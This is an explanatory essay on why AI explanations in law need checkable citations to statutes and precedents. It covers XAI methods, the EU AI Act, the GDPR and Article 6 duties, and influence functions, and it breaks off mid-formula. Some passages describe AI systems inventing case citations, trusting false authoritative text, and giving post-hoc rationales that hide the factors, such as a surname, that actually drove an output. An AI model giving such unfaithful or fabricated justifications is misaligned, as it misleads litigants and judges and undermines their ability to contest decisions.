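# Why AI explanations are harder in law: citing statutes and precedents as a condition of reliability

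## What counts as a reason in law, and what explainable AI usually offers

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a field of computer science concerned with making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Most of its methods identify causes by measuring which parts of the input moved a system towards its output. Lawyers who ask for an explanation usually want a legal justification, meaning an argument from authority and facts to a conclusion, which other people can check and contest. In law, an authority is a source of law, such as a statute or a court decision, whose origin gives a court a reason to decide a certain way. An AI system that finds law for a solicitor or drafts reasons for a judge could explain the causes of its output well and still offer nothing that a court can use.

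### How lawyers justify a conclusion

Suppose a by-law forbids vehicles in the park, and an appeal court has decided that "vehicle" includes anything with a motor. Dana rode an electric scooter across the park's grass, so Dana broke the by-law. This is a complete legal justification, with a rule from an authority, an interpretation of the rule, the facts, and a conclusion. Law schools teach a similar scheme called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, use it to sort the difficulties that judging poses for AI. They point out that IRAC has no separate step for the facts, although evidence takes up a good part of any trial. They also note that a judge must reach a judgment even when the law is unclear.

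On the standard account, which Schauer (2008) gives in *Authority and Authorities*, the appeal court's view of what a vehicle was matters because of its source. Ordinary reasons depend on their content. I eat spinach because it is good for me, and if it weren't, I would lose that reason. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Cardozo of New York's highest court decided that a manufacturer could be liable to a consumer who had no contract with it, because he thought this was the better rule. A judge in a lower New York court then had to reach the same result even if she thought the rule was bad. Lawyers therefore cite a source for nearly everything, and *Dethroning the Hierarchy of Authority* observes that the American profession regards legal analysis without one as illegitimate.

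Some legal sources are binding authority, which a given court must follow, and others are persuasive authority, which it may follow. A federal trial judge in Manhattan must follow the appeal court for that region and the United States Supreme Court, but may ignore the decisions of the federal trial court in Brooklyn. Schauer prefers the word "optional" to "persuasive", because a judge who has been persuaded by the reasoning no longer needs the authority.

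A precedent is an earlier decision used as authority in a later case, and courts rank precedents by the court that made them. The UK Supreme Court set out the ranking for England and Wales in *Willers v Joyce* (2016). A circuit judge must follow the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. A High Court judge must follow the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. The Court of Appeal must follow the Supreme Court and, with narrow exceptions, its own earlier decisions. A higher court can overrule a lower court's precedent, which then no longer states the law. The highest court has been able to depart from its own decisions since 1966, though it does so sparingly.

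The same judgment discusses *Spectrum Plus*, a case in which the trial judge had to choose between earlier Court of Appeal decisions and a newer, contrary one from the Privy Council. The Privy Council is a final court of appeal for various Commonwealth countries and territories. Mostly the same senior judges sit there as in the UK's top court, but it is not a UK court, so its decisions are normally only persuasive in England. The trial judge followed the Privy Council, and the Court of Appeal reversed the decision. The House of Lords, then the top court, restored the trial judge's result and overruled the earlier Court of Appeal decisions, but the majority held that the judge had been wrong to disregard them. An AI system graded on whether it predicts the final outcome would be marked correct even if it made the same mistake.

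A decision can bind later courts only through its holding, the part that settles the legal question, and not through the judges' other remarks. Its authority also depends on where it is cited. Scottish courts, for example, have traditionally regarded the top court's judgments in English appeals as highly persuasive at most. For statutes, a court normally applies the version that was in force when the events happened, and Linna and Linna add that transitional provisions can bring different parts of one statute into force on different days. A special law, such as one on consumers, also displaces a general law on sales, so the system must first work out whether the buyer was a consumer.

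The authority of precedent varies between legal families. In common-law systems, such as those of England and the United States, precedents bind under the doctrine of *stare decisis*. In the civil-law systems of continental Europe, judges start from codes and statutes, and no formal rule makes a single precedent binding, but a steady line of decisions from the higher courts (*jurisprudence constante*) carries great weight. A search tool for either family has to find precedents, but it cannot treat their rank in the same way. *Legal-R1* (2026) describes a Chinese legal search system that sorts results partly by court rank, using a numerical weight: 1.1 for 195 cases from high people's courts, 1.05 for 3,731 from intermediate courts, and 1.0 for the other 49,351. These weights seem defensible as a rough measure of how much notice a Chinese judge might take of each case. In England, a Supreme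 Court holding settles the point for lower courts, so weighting it only a tenth more than a circuit judge's decision would misrepresent its authority.

A legal citation contains much of this information. The citation "*Campbell v. the United Kingdom*, no. 13590/88, 25 March 1992, § 48" gives the parties, the case number, the date and the pinpoint, which is the exact page or paragraph the writer relies on. A lawyer can tell the year, the court and therefore the rank of *Willers v Joyce* from its reference, [2016] UKSC 44. The proposition is the statement of law that the writer cites the source to support.

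### What explainable AI offers instead

Feature attribution is the most familiar family of XAI methods. It scores how much each part of the input moved the output. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, makes many altered copies of a text by deleting words, runs the model on every copy, and then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights become the words' scores. SHAP, published by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Suppose a model reads an account of events in a prison and puts the probability of a human rights violation at 0.90. Hide the words "opened" and "solicitor" and the figure falls to 0.40; put back "opened" alone and it rises to 0.60; put back "solicitor" alone and it rises to 0.50. "Opened" thus adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if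 it comes second, an average of 0.30. "Solicitor" adds 0.10 or 0.30, an average of 0.20. The two scores add up to the whole gap between 0.40 and 0.90. (These numbers are invented. With hundreds of words there are far too many orders to try, so in practice the software estimates the averages.)

Attention maps come from inside the model. Most modern language models, which are programs trained to predict text, process a passage in layers. Each layer rebuilds the internal representation of each word as a weighted mixture of the representations of other words. The weights are called attention, and for any one word they add up to one. An attention map displays them as darker or lighter shading over the text. Producing the map takes almost no extra computation, which may be why it is so common in legal work. Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues surveyed 40 papers on explainable language processing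 for law in *Explainable NLLP* and found that attention maps were the main technique among systems that explain single decisions using the model's own internals. They also report that researchers dispute the technique's value. One difficulty is that after a few layers the representation stored at the word "letter" already includes information from neighbouring words, so a heavy weight on "letter" need not mean that the word itself mattered.

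A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the output. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a credit applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan had the applicant been 50 or younger. Software produces such explanations by searching for a small, preferably realistic change that would reverse the model's decision. Of the three methods, this comes closest to how lawyers argue, since they too ask whether a case would have come out differently on slightly different facts. But it gives no reason why the difference should count. A bank may be allowed to consider a customer's debts but not the customer's age, and the counterfactual takes the same form in both cases.

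XAI researchers distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human reader, and faithful if the reasons it gives helped produce the output. For example, a model might have learned that a certain registry's letterhead goes with successful appeals. A faithful explanation would cite the letterhead and be unconvincing, while a fluent paragraph about proportionality could convince readers even if proportionality had no influence on the output. Much of the evidence that people like an explanation concerns only its plausibility. Resck and colleagues describe an experiment on legal summaries in which attention highlights made reviewers faster and raised their trust, but neither result shows that the highlights accurately reflected how the model worked. Medvedeva (2025), in *Law is ready for AI, but is AI ready for law?*, complains that researchers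 often grade machine-written legal reasoning by its word overlap with a reference text, which rewards a system for sounding like a judge.

Highlights do not even reliably convince lawyers. Górski, who has built and tested such tools, reports that lawyers who saw passages with the most influential fragments marked were unsure what to make of them, because they were used to facts, evidence and chains of argument. The summary reviewers who worked faster were using the highlights to find things, and a coloured phrase works well enough for that. Górski explains the mismatch with a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, how someone came to a conclusion, and the context of justification, how they defend it. Judges, for example, are not expected to publish a record of the brain activity behind their decisions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*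 (2026) makes the same point about LIME and SHAP, arguing that a feature's contribution does not in itself amount to a legal justification.

### A letter from a solicitor

The case of Thomas Campbell illustrates this gap. He was serving a life sentence for murder in Scottish prisons, some of them far from his solicitor in Glasgow, who was advising him on matters including a claim for damages over an assault by a prison officer. The prison rules required the governor or a deputy to read every letter to or from a prisoner, and the authorities exempted only letters about Campbell's application to the European human rights bodies in Strasbourg. Campbell complained that this breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which gives everyone a right to respect for their correspondence. A public authority may interfere with that right only if the law allows it and the interference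 is necessary in a democratic society for one of several listed aims, such as preventing crime.

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Campbell v. the United Kingdom* (1992), took these requirements in order. It found that the interference had a basis in Scottish law and a legitimate aim, preventing disorder or crime, but was not necessary. In paragraph 48 the Court held that prison staff may open a lawyer's letter when they have reasonable cause to believe that it contains an illicit enclosure which normal means of detection have failed to disclose. They should not read it, and there should be a safeguard, such as opening it in front of the prisoner. Staff may read the letter only in exceptional circumstances, when they have reasonable cause to believe that someone is abusing the privilege and that the contents endanger security or other people, or are otherwise criminal. "Reasonable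 cause" requires facts that would satisfy an objective observer.

Suppose that in the spring of 1993, an officer in a Scottish prison opens a solicitor's letter to a prisoner, out of the prisoner's sight and without suspecting anything. The prisoner later complains to Strasbourg. The table compares a legal justification with a word-highlighting explanation that uses the invented scores from above.

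| Step | Legal justification | Word highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Article 8: no interference with correspondence unless lawful and necessary for a listed aim | Nothing |
| Interpretation | Paragraph 48 of the *Campbell* judgment: opening requires reasonable cause to suspect an illicit enclosure | Nothing |
| Facts | An officer opened a solicitor's letter, without suspicion and without the prisoner present | "opened" +0.30, "solicitor" +0.20 |
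| Reply to the other side | Paragraph 52: the mere possibility of abuse does not outweigh confidentiality | Nothing |
| Conclusion | Breach of Article 8 | "Violation", probability 0.90 |

Because the highlighted words are sensible, a reader who knows the case will supply the missing argument and wrongly credit the machine with it. A reader can't tell from the scores why a solicitor's letter differs from a brother's. The scores also don't identify the decisive fact, that the officer had no grounds for suspicion, which is an absence and may not correspond to any word in the text. Most importantly, the prison's lawyer has no way to answer a score of +0.30. The lawyer can reply to the middle column that there had been a tip-off about drugs, and the dispute then has a definite subject.

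### Eight conditions for a citation that explains

Each objection the lawyer could raise to the middle column gives us a condition that a good citation-based explanation has to meet.

1. The source exists. Language models can produce convincing references to cases that no court ever decided, and lawyers have filed them, most famously in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system first searches a collection of documents and then has a language model answer from what it found.

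2. The citation identifies the source correctly. At least three Strasbourg judgments against the United Kingdom have a Campbell in the title. An online human rights guide has an entry headed *Campbell v. the United Kingdom*, dated 25 March 1992, in which Mr Campbell is "one of the applicants", refuses to attend disciplinary hearings, and loses a complaint that he was not properly told of the accusation. None of that belongs to the 1992 case, which had a single applicant and concerned his letters. The details most likely come from the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Campbell and Fell v. the United Kingdom* (1984). The entry's account of the rule on lawyers' letters is accurate, so a reader who checked only that would miss the mix-up.

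3. The source supports the proposition. A reader who turns to the pinpoint should find the claim stated there or clearly implied. "Prison staff may never open a lawyer's letter" fails the test, since paragraph 48 allows it for reasonable cause. A real source cited for something that is not in it is misrepresented authority, and it is harder to catch than an invented case because the reference checks out.

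4. The source was good law on the relevant date. Scottish standing orders of 1988 let prison staff read letters from legal advisers that did not concern proceedings already under way. After the judgment the authorities issued a new circular, in force from 12 October 1992, under which such letters pass unopened except in exceptional cases; the text is in a follow-up resolution on the legal database Lexploria. Someone who cites the 1988 order for a letter opened in 1993 has a genuine source, accurately quoted, and five months out of date or more.

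5. The source has authority in this court. In Strasbourg, *Campbell* is the Court's own precedent. A Scottish court in 1993 stood in a different relation to it, because Parliament had not yet made Convention rights directly enforceable in British courts. AI systems stumble here. *CrossLex* (2026), a benchmark that covers several jurisdictions, shows language models reaching plausible conclusions on a set of facts and then failing to match each conclusion to the country whose law produces it, even though they do well on questions about one country at a time.

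6. The source applies to these facts. Had the officer acted on a specific tip about drugs in the envelope, the same paragraph 48 would favour the prison. Lawyers call this distinguishing a case, and a good deal of advocacy consists of it.

7. Contrary authority has an answer. In 1990 a Scottish court had upheld the very rule under which staff read Campbell's mail. The Strasbourg Court's own *Silver* judgment of 1983 accepted that some control over prisoners' letters is compatible with the Convention. One judge, whose partial dissent Lexploria also reproduces, cited *Silver* and found nothing in the earlier case law that tied prison authorities' hands so tightly over general letters, as opposed to letters about litigation. A justification that passes over these in silence looks stronger than it is.

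8. The output depended on the source. If a system reaches its answer first and attaches a suitable citation afterwards, it is engaged in post-rationalization, and the citation is decoration.

Anyone with access to a law library can check whether a cited source exists, whether it is correctly identified, and what it says. Deciding whether it was in force, binds the court, fits the facts and holds up against contrary cases takes legal judgment, and competent lawyers will sometimes disagree. The text of an explanation cannot show whether the system's verdict depended on the source. Someone has to test that by experimenting on the system, for instance by swapping the cited law and checking whether the verdict changes.

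That last condition is especially important when a system handles thousands of cases and people rely on its stated reasons to predict what it will do next. If those reasons did not produce the current output, they don't help predict the next one, and they can hide a factor that the law forbids the decision-maker to consider, such as the applicant's nationality. The legal realists, a school of thought that Schauer describes as dominant among sophisticated American lawyers, hold that judges largely decide cases on other grounds and add the citations afterwards. If they are right, human judges fail the condition too, and the legal system still functions. This objection seems sound for a single opinion that a judge reads, checks and signs, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on where it came from.

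### Is law really harder than medicine?

The argument that AI explanations are harder in law rests on what makes a legal answer right. A biopsy may settle whether a doctor's diagnosis is correct, whatever the textbook says. A legal conclusion is correct when it follows from sources that have authority in the relevant place and time, and no test independent of those sources can confirm it. A legal AI system therefore cannot first be shown to be accurate and then be excused from giving its sources, as a scanner that finds tumours reliably might be.

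But doctors also cite clinical guidelines and trials. Few of them have read every trial behind the guidelines they follow, and guidelines differ between countries and go out of date. Schauer concedes that researchers in science generally also accept colleagues' conclusions on trust all the time, and that the judge and scholar Richard Posner exaggerated in calling authority inimical to scientific inquiry. Schauer claims only that authority plays a far larger role in law. On that view, law and medicine differ in degree, and most of the eight conditions also apply to medicine, where citing an invented trial is as bad as citing an invented case in law.

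In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) compared law and medicine by testing seven language models. They created 1,127 multiple-choice legal questions about European Union acts that repeal, correct, extend or otherwise affect one another, and used established examination questions for medicine. They gave the models source texts, which in some runs they altered to mislead, changing the date a legal act took effect or a test result in a patient's history. Verified sources reliably helped the models on medical questions. On legal questions, the models struggled to tell useful citations from misleading ones, and the larger models were more prone to trust false text that looked authoritative.

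The finding supports the view that law is harder, but less decisively than it first appears, because some of the gap may come from the materials. The medical source texts were passages that a model had written to be helpful, whereas the legal ones were pairs of real EU documents, and the legal questions were designed to depend on how acts relate to each other. Most of the models tested were also small, and even the largest is well behind the best systems of late 2026.

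What survives, I would say if pressed for a verdict on the evidence, is narrower than the slogan.

The date of a source and its rank in the particular court matter in law in a way they seldom do in medicine. Judges have to follow a binding precedent, even one they think is badly reasoned, as the trial judge in *Spectrum Plus* found out, whereas a doctor who learns that a clinical trial was badly run has a reason to stop relying on it. Law is easier in another respect, because statutes and judgments are texts and anyone can check a citation against its source.

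### The argument that machines can already explain enough

A different challenge comes from *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017), written by a group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists convened at Harvard. The paper examines when American law demands explanations from people. This varies a great deal. A judge who passes a criminal sentence must explain it, for example, but nobody can compel a jury to explain why it believed a witness. The paper finds much less variation in the content of explanations, as people typically want to know whether and how certain factors affected the outcome. An explanation should therefore answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a given factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently.

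They argue that one can mostly get answers to such questions from a machine without inspecting its internal workings. To learn whether race affected a loan decision, one submits the same application with only the race changed. They make the idea precise by separating the AI system from an explanation system. Given an input *x*, the AI system produces a prediction *ŷ*, and the explanation system produces a human-readable rule that yields its own prediction *ỹ*. The explanation is locally faithful if *ỹ* and *ŷ* agree for *x* and for inputs close to it. A regulator could measure how often that holds without the company revealing its trade secrets. They conclude that, for now, AI systems should meet a standard similar to the one people meet.

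They acknowledge that the relevant factors must be identified in advance, while in litigation the list often emerges only afterwards. If age wasn't recorded, for example, nobody can test whether another factor is standing in for it. It is also unclear what changing only the gender of a face in a photograph would mean.

Their definition has a deeper limit. They first say that an explanation of a decision generally means the reasons or justifications for it, but then define it as an understandable description of how a decision-maker got from inputs to a conclusion, which leaves out justification. This matters little for loans and hiring, because the law has already named the forbidden factors and the only remaining question is whether they played a part. In *Campbell*, the parties disagreed about whether a prison rule allowing staff to open the letters was compatible with Article 8. Everyone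 knew that staff could open them because of the rule, so the inputs were hardly at issue, and varying them could not have settled the disagreement.

Their test is still useful in cases like that one if the cited authority counts as an input. If the system still outputs "violation" after paragraph 48 is removed, or replaced with a rule that lets staff open any letter, the citation did not produce the answer.

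## What European law requires AI used by courts to explain

Three bodies of European law can require an explanation when a judge uses AI to help decide a case. The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that treats AI systems largely as products, places duties on the system's maker and the court that uses it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to information about decisions software makes about them. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial, obliges courts to give reasons for their judgments. Only Article 6 clearly requires a legal justification. The AI Act and the GDPR mainly concern how a system worked and what part it played in the decision, so a court could comply with both and still leave the losing party unsure which law justified the result.

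### Which court tools the AI Act covers

The AI Act reserves most of its duties for systems it classes as high-risk, and its Annex III lists high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers AI intended to help a judicial authority (a court or similar body) research and interpret facts and the law and apply the law to a concrete set of facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and comparable procedures. Recital 61, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, says that such systems could affect the rule of law and the right to a fair trial, and that AI may support a judge's decision but not replace it. The recital excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments.

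The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which the European Commission published in May, classify a system as high-risk if it reads the file, finds the applicable law and drafts the judgment, or if it drafts undisputed payment orders. A system that picks out precedents by analysing the facts of the case is also high-risk, but one that only searches a database by keyword or area of law is not. Transcribing a hearing is not high-risk either, though that may change if the software also summarises the key arguments. A supplier cannot avoid the high-risk class merely by promising that a judge will review every draft, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

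The Commission's reading of point 8(a) looks open to challenge. The point joins research and application with the word "and", yet the Commission treats either one as sufficient. That makes sense as policy, since bad research can spoil a judgment as surely as bad application can, but the supplier of a research-only system could argue that the text requires both.

The guidance also treats summaries unevenly. Under the draft guidelines, a system that identifies the relevant legal aspects of the sources it retrieves and summarises them is likely to be high-risk. But the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page exempts a public case-law database that summarises decisions and search results, because it performs only narrow procedural tasks. The database's maker therefore has none of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even though a summary of a judgment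 makes a claim about what the judges decided. If the summary gets the holding wrong, a judge who relies on it will misrepresent the case.

AI for the parties and their lawyers also falls outside point 8(a), since they do not act on the court's behalf. The invented precedents in *Mata v. Avianca* came from a chatbot that a lawyer used, so the provision would not have covered it. A court-appointed expert, however, can count as acting for the court.

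All of this could change, because the guidelines are a draft for consultation. The Commission also notes in the accompanying *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, because neither the technical standards nor the national regulators were ready. A system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If courts count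 as public authorities here, a court that installs a drafting system in 2027 and leaves it unchanged could use it until August 2030 before the high-risk requirements apply.

The text does not settle when Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation, starts to apply to courts. The amendment did not postpone its chapter, so on its face it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that make a court's system high-risk do not apply yet. The exemption for older systems also covers their users, and it exempts them from "this Regulation", not just from the postponed chapter. The better reading is probably that nobody can rely on Article 86 against a court before December 2027.

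### What the maker and the court must explain

Article 13 requires the maker of a system (the "provider") to make it transparent enough for the court (the "deployer") to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The maker must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it creates risks. The maker of a drafting system might have to disclose, for instance, that it tested the system on tenancy cases but not on insolvency.

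Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to build the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine), and disregard or reverse what it produces. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, read the Act's requirements as favouring systems designed to be understandable over explanations added afterwards.

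Neither article mentions statutes or precedents. One can argue that a drafting system without checkable citations fails Article 13, because a judge cannot interpret a draft judgment without seeing its sources. This is a good argument, but it infers a requirement specific to law from provisions that apply equally to credit scoring and exam marking.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain AI-assisted decisions a right to an explanation. In the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when a deployer takes a decision based on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can require the deployer to explain, clearly and in a meaningful way, what role the system played in reaching it and what the "main elements" of the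 decision were. Article 26(11) obliges deployers to tell people that they are subject to such a system, and few would otherwise know to ask for an explanation.

The "main elements" are the closest the AI Act comes to requiring legal reasons. BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge an AI decision effectively. On that view, a court's explanation might have to include the rule it applied. But the right applies only where EU law does not already provide for it elsewhere, and EU or national law can make exceptions. A losing party also normally has the judgment already, so Article 86 mostly adds information about the AI system.

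### The procedure "actually applied"

The EU's top court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, has already interpreted the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the judgment calls CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked how it had reached that result, the firm said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the firm had not explained enough, and CK was still trying to enforce that ruling years later. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had scored on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned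 the same value.

The Court of Justice held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough. The right exists so that people can state their view and contest the decision. A company that claims that the material contains trade secrets must give it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

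The word "actually" in effect makes faithfulness a legal requirement. A sensible general account of credit scoring would breach the GDPR if it did not describe how the firm had scored CK. As an example of what an opaque system can hide, Prajescu and Confalonieri cite a Dutch tax office model for spotting childcare benefit fraud that was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality. Telling those families how the model would have treated them if they had held only one nationality could have exposed the problem.

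For courts, the main limit on this right is that it applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a judge reads an AI draft critically and rewrites it, the right does not apply. It is less clear whether it applies if she signs the draft unread. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 2023, the Court of Justice treated a credit score as an automated decision in itself where a lender draws strongly on it, and a litigant could try the same argument with a draft judgment. National legislation can also restrict the right in order to protect judicial proceedings.

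### The duty to give reasons

The European Court of Human Rights derives the duty to give reasons from the right to a fair hearing. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a landlord sued to evict a tenant, who argued among other things that the landlord had sued too late. The Spanish appeal court ruled for the landlord without mentioning that argument. The European Court accepted that judges need not answer every argument in detail and that the extent of the duty varies with the decision. It still found a violation, because nobody could tell whether the Spanish judges had overlooked the argument or rejected it, or, if they had rejected it, why.

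This duty covers the text of the judgment, not how the judge reached it. The 2025 guidance on AI from the judiciary of England and Wales reflects this distinction. (The United Kingdom is outside the EU, and so outside the AI Act, but the Convention still binds it.) Under the guidance, judges do not generally have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, but they must check the accuracy of anything an AI tool gives them before relying on it, and they are personally responsible for what appears in their name.

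The 2018 ethical charter of the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) states that legal professionals should always be able to go back to the judicial decisions and data that produced a result, and should not be bound by that result. Prajescu and Confalonieri report that UNESCO's general recommendation on AI ethics adds that people should have access to the reasons for decisions affecting their rights and freedoms. The UNESCO recommendation is not binding either.

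The duty to give reasons under Article 6 does not guarantee that every citation in a judgment is real, because the European Court of Human Rights enforces the article with some restraint. The Court does not decide afresh what national law means, and it intervenes over a legal mistake only when the mistake is so manifest that it amounts to a denial of justice. It would probably let stand a judgment that rested on three sound grounds and one invented precedent. But if the whole decision depended on the invented case, as a Mississippi federal court's 2025 order largely depended on false sources, the Court could well find a violation.

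### One judge and one draft

In a hypothetical case in 2028, a judge in an EU country uses an AI system that came on the market that year. A landlord wants to evict a tenant for subletting a room. The tenant replies that the landlord had known about the lodger for a year, and that the tenancy statute gives landlords only six months from discovery to sue. The system reads the file, retrieves the law and drafts a judgment in the landlord's favour. The draft quotes the lease, the statutory ban on subletting and two appeal decisions, but omits the six-month limit. The judge reads the draft, changes two sentences and signs it.

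| Duty | Who owes it to whom | What would satisfy it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Maker to court | Instructions with test results and known weaknesses | Any legal source for this judgment |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Maker, for the judge's benefit | A design that lets the judge understand and discard the draft | A judge who opens the statute |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Court to tenant | What the system did, and the main elements of the decision | An answer to the six-month argument |
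| GDPR | Court to tenant, if the decision was solely automated | The procedure and principles actually applied to his data | Whether the law allows the result |
| Convention, Article 6 | Court to both parties | An answer to the six-month argument, with its legal basis | Any mention of AI |

Suppose the tenant invokes Article 86 and the court frankly explains that the system retrieved twelve decisions, proposed the outcome and wrote all but two sentences of the judgment. The court adds that the main element was unauthorised subletting, and that the draft would have gone the other way if the landlord had consented in writing. This is a good explanation of the kind the AI Act requires, but the judgment still breaches Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, for the same reason as in *Ruiz Torija*.

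Suppose instead that the judge notices the omission before signing. She finds a supreme court decision under which the six months run only from written notice of the subletting, checks it, and adds a paragraph. The tenant now has a justification he can attack on appeal, perhaps by producing a letter he once sent to the landlord. The court has met Article 6 even if the judgment never mentions AI. But the court breaches Article 86 if it refuses to tell him what the drafting system did.

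The case is harder if the judgment contains that paragraph but the system leaned towards the landlord because of the tenant's foreign surname. The text would not reveal this. An explanation of the procedure actually applied would have to disclose it, but the GDPR gives the tenant a right to that explanation only if the judge's own part was nominal. It is unclear whether the system's "role" under Article 86 includes the reason it favoured one side. If the role covers only the tasks the system performed, the tenant may have no right to learn about the bias.

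### Can a machine's explanation replace a judge's reasons?

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, doubt that explanations given to people affected by AI can serve the purposes that reasons serve in law. They argue that the law requires reasons largely to restrain human decision-makers. An official who has to write reasons works more slowly and carefully, and looks for a result she can defend. Giving reasons also helps the losing side contest the decision, treats the people involved as capable of following an argument, and makes the decision and the body that made it easier to accept.

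Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think a machine's explanation serves most of these purposes poorly. It has no human decision-maker to restrain, does not express respect as a judge's reasons do, and often is not what lawyers would call an explanation. But it is very good at making people accept a decision. They see this as a danger, because a fluent explanation can manipulate people into accepting something they ought to have challenged. They conclude that a right to explanation could in some cases do its holders more harm than good.

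The argument is strongest for fully automated decisions. The tenancy case still has a judge who is bound by Article 6, so the concern there is that a ready-made draft weakens the discipline that writing imposes on her. Judges sometimes complain that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they could not put the reasons for a provisional result into words and had to change their minds. A judge who receives a finished draft may never have that experience.

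Giving reasons may restrain a machine to some extent. Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this can alter the answer. A duty to explain may also restrain the people who build a system. A company that has to tell customers how it scores them has a motive to drop factors it would be ashamed to name.

Prajescu and Confalonieri are more hopeful about explanations that take the form of arguments. They favour computational argumentation, in which software constructs arguments for and against a conclusion and works out which ones withstand the others. They consider this the best fit for the GDPR and the AI Act because legal conclusions are open to challenge, depend on values, and can be defeated by a better argument. In the tenancy case, such a system would treat the six-month limit as an attack on the landlord's claim, and the tenant could see what, if anything,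 defeated that attack.

That answers the complaint that machines give the losing side nothing to contest, as long as somebody has put the six-month limit into the system. It also reduces the risk of manipulation. If the software reaches its conclusion by weighing the arguments it displays, the explanation is faithful, and a lawyer can look for the false step. But a judge who simply adopts the result still lacks the discipline that writing imposes. Prajescu and Confalonieri also list testing in real judicial settings among the work still to be done.

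## Explaining predictions of human rights judgments by precedent

Explaining the procedure a system actually applied requires first finding out what the system relied on. For a credit score, this means the personal data that affected the result, and for a legal prediction it should also include the legal authorities that did. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (Valvoda and Cotterell, 2024) proposed a way to identify these authorities for software that predicts judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The software consisted of classifiers, programs that sort texts into fixed categories. Each classifier took the facts of a case as input and predicted which articles of the Convention the Court had found violated, without giving reasons or citing anything. Valvoda and Cotterell asked which earlier cases had shaped the predictions, and whether judges would have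 treated those cases as precedents.

The language models they used, BERT and LEGAL-BERT, are now outdated. Google released BERT in 2018, and LEGAL-BERT is a version trained on legal text.

### Why they looked for whole cases

Earlier researchers explained such predictions by highlighting the words, sentences or paragraphs of the facts that influenced the model. Valvoda and Cotterell object that no accepted legal theory explains how a single word or sentence affects the outcome of a case. Lawyers argue by relating the facts to earlier decisions, and highlighting the facts doesn't show those decisions, as in the prison letter example.

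A classifier of this kind takes only the facts of the new case as input. Earlier cases can therefore affect its predictions only through training, so Valvoda and Cotterell treat the training cases as the model's possible precedents. They used 8,344 cases for training and 913 for testing, covering 14 articles. For each article, a case had one of three outcomes: a violation, no violation, or no claim. They also extracted the names of the cases that each judgment cited.

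The Simple model predicts only whether there was a violation, so it treats "no violation found" and "no violation claimed" as the same outcome. The Joint model predicts the three outcomes separately. Training each kind of model on top of both BERT and LEGAL-BERT produced four models.

### Measuring the influence of one training case

A straightforward way to measure how much a model relies on an earlier case is to delete that case from the training data, retrain the model, and see how much its loss on a new case rises. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the outcome the Court reached. If deleting *Campbell* made the model much less sure of the Court's outcome in a new case on prisoners' letters, the model had relied on *Campbell*. But testing every training case this way would require training the model more than 8,000 times.

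Influence functions estimate the same effect without retraining. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) traces them to work in robust statistics from 1974, and Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning in 2017. Instead of deleting training case *z*, one imagines giving it slightly more weight. Training looks for the parameters (the numbers inside the model) that make the average loss smallest, and calculus shows how those best parameters would shift if *z* counted for a little more. One then works out how that shift would change the loss on the new case, *z′*. The result is:

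ι(*z*, *z′*) = −∇ℓ(*z′*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*z*)

- ι(*z*, *z′*) is the influence score, the rate at which the loss on the new case changes as the training case gains weight.
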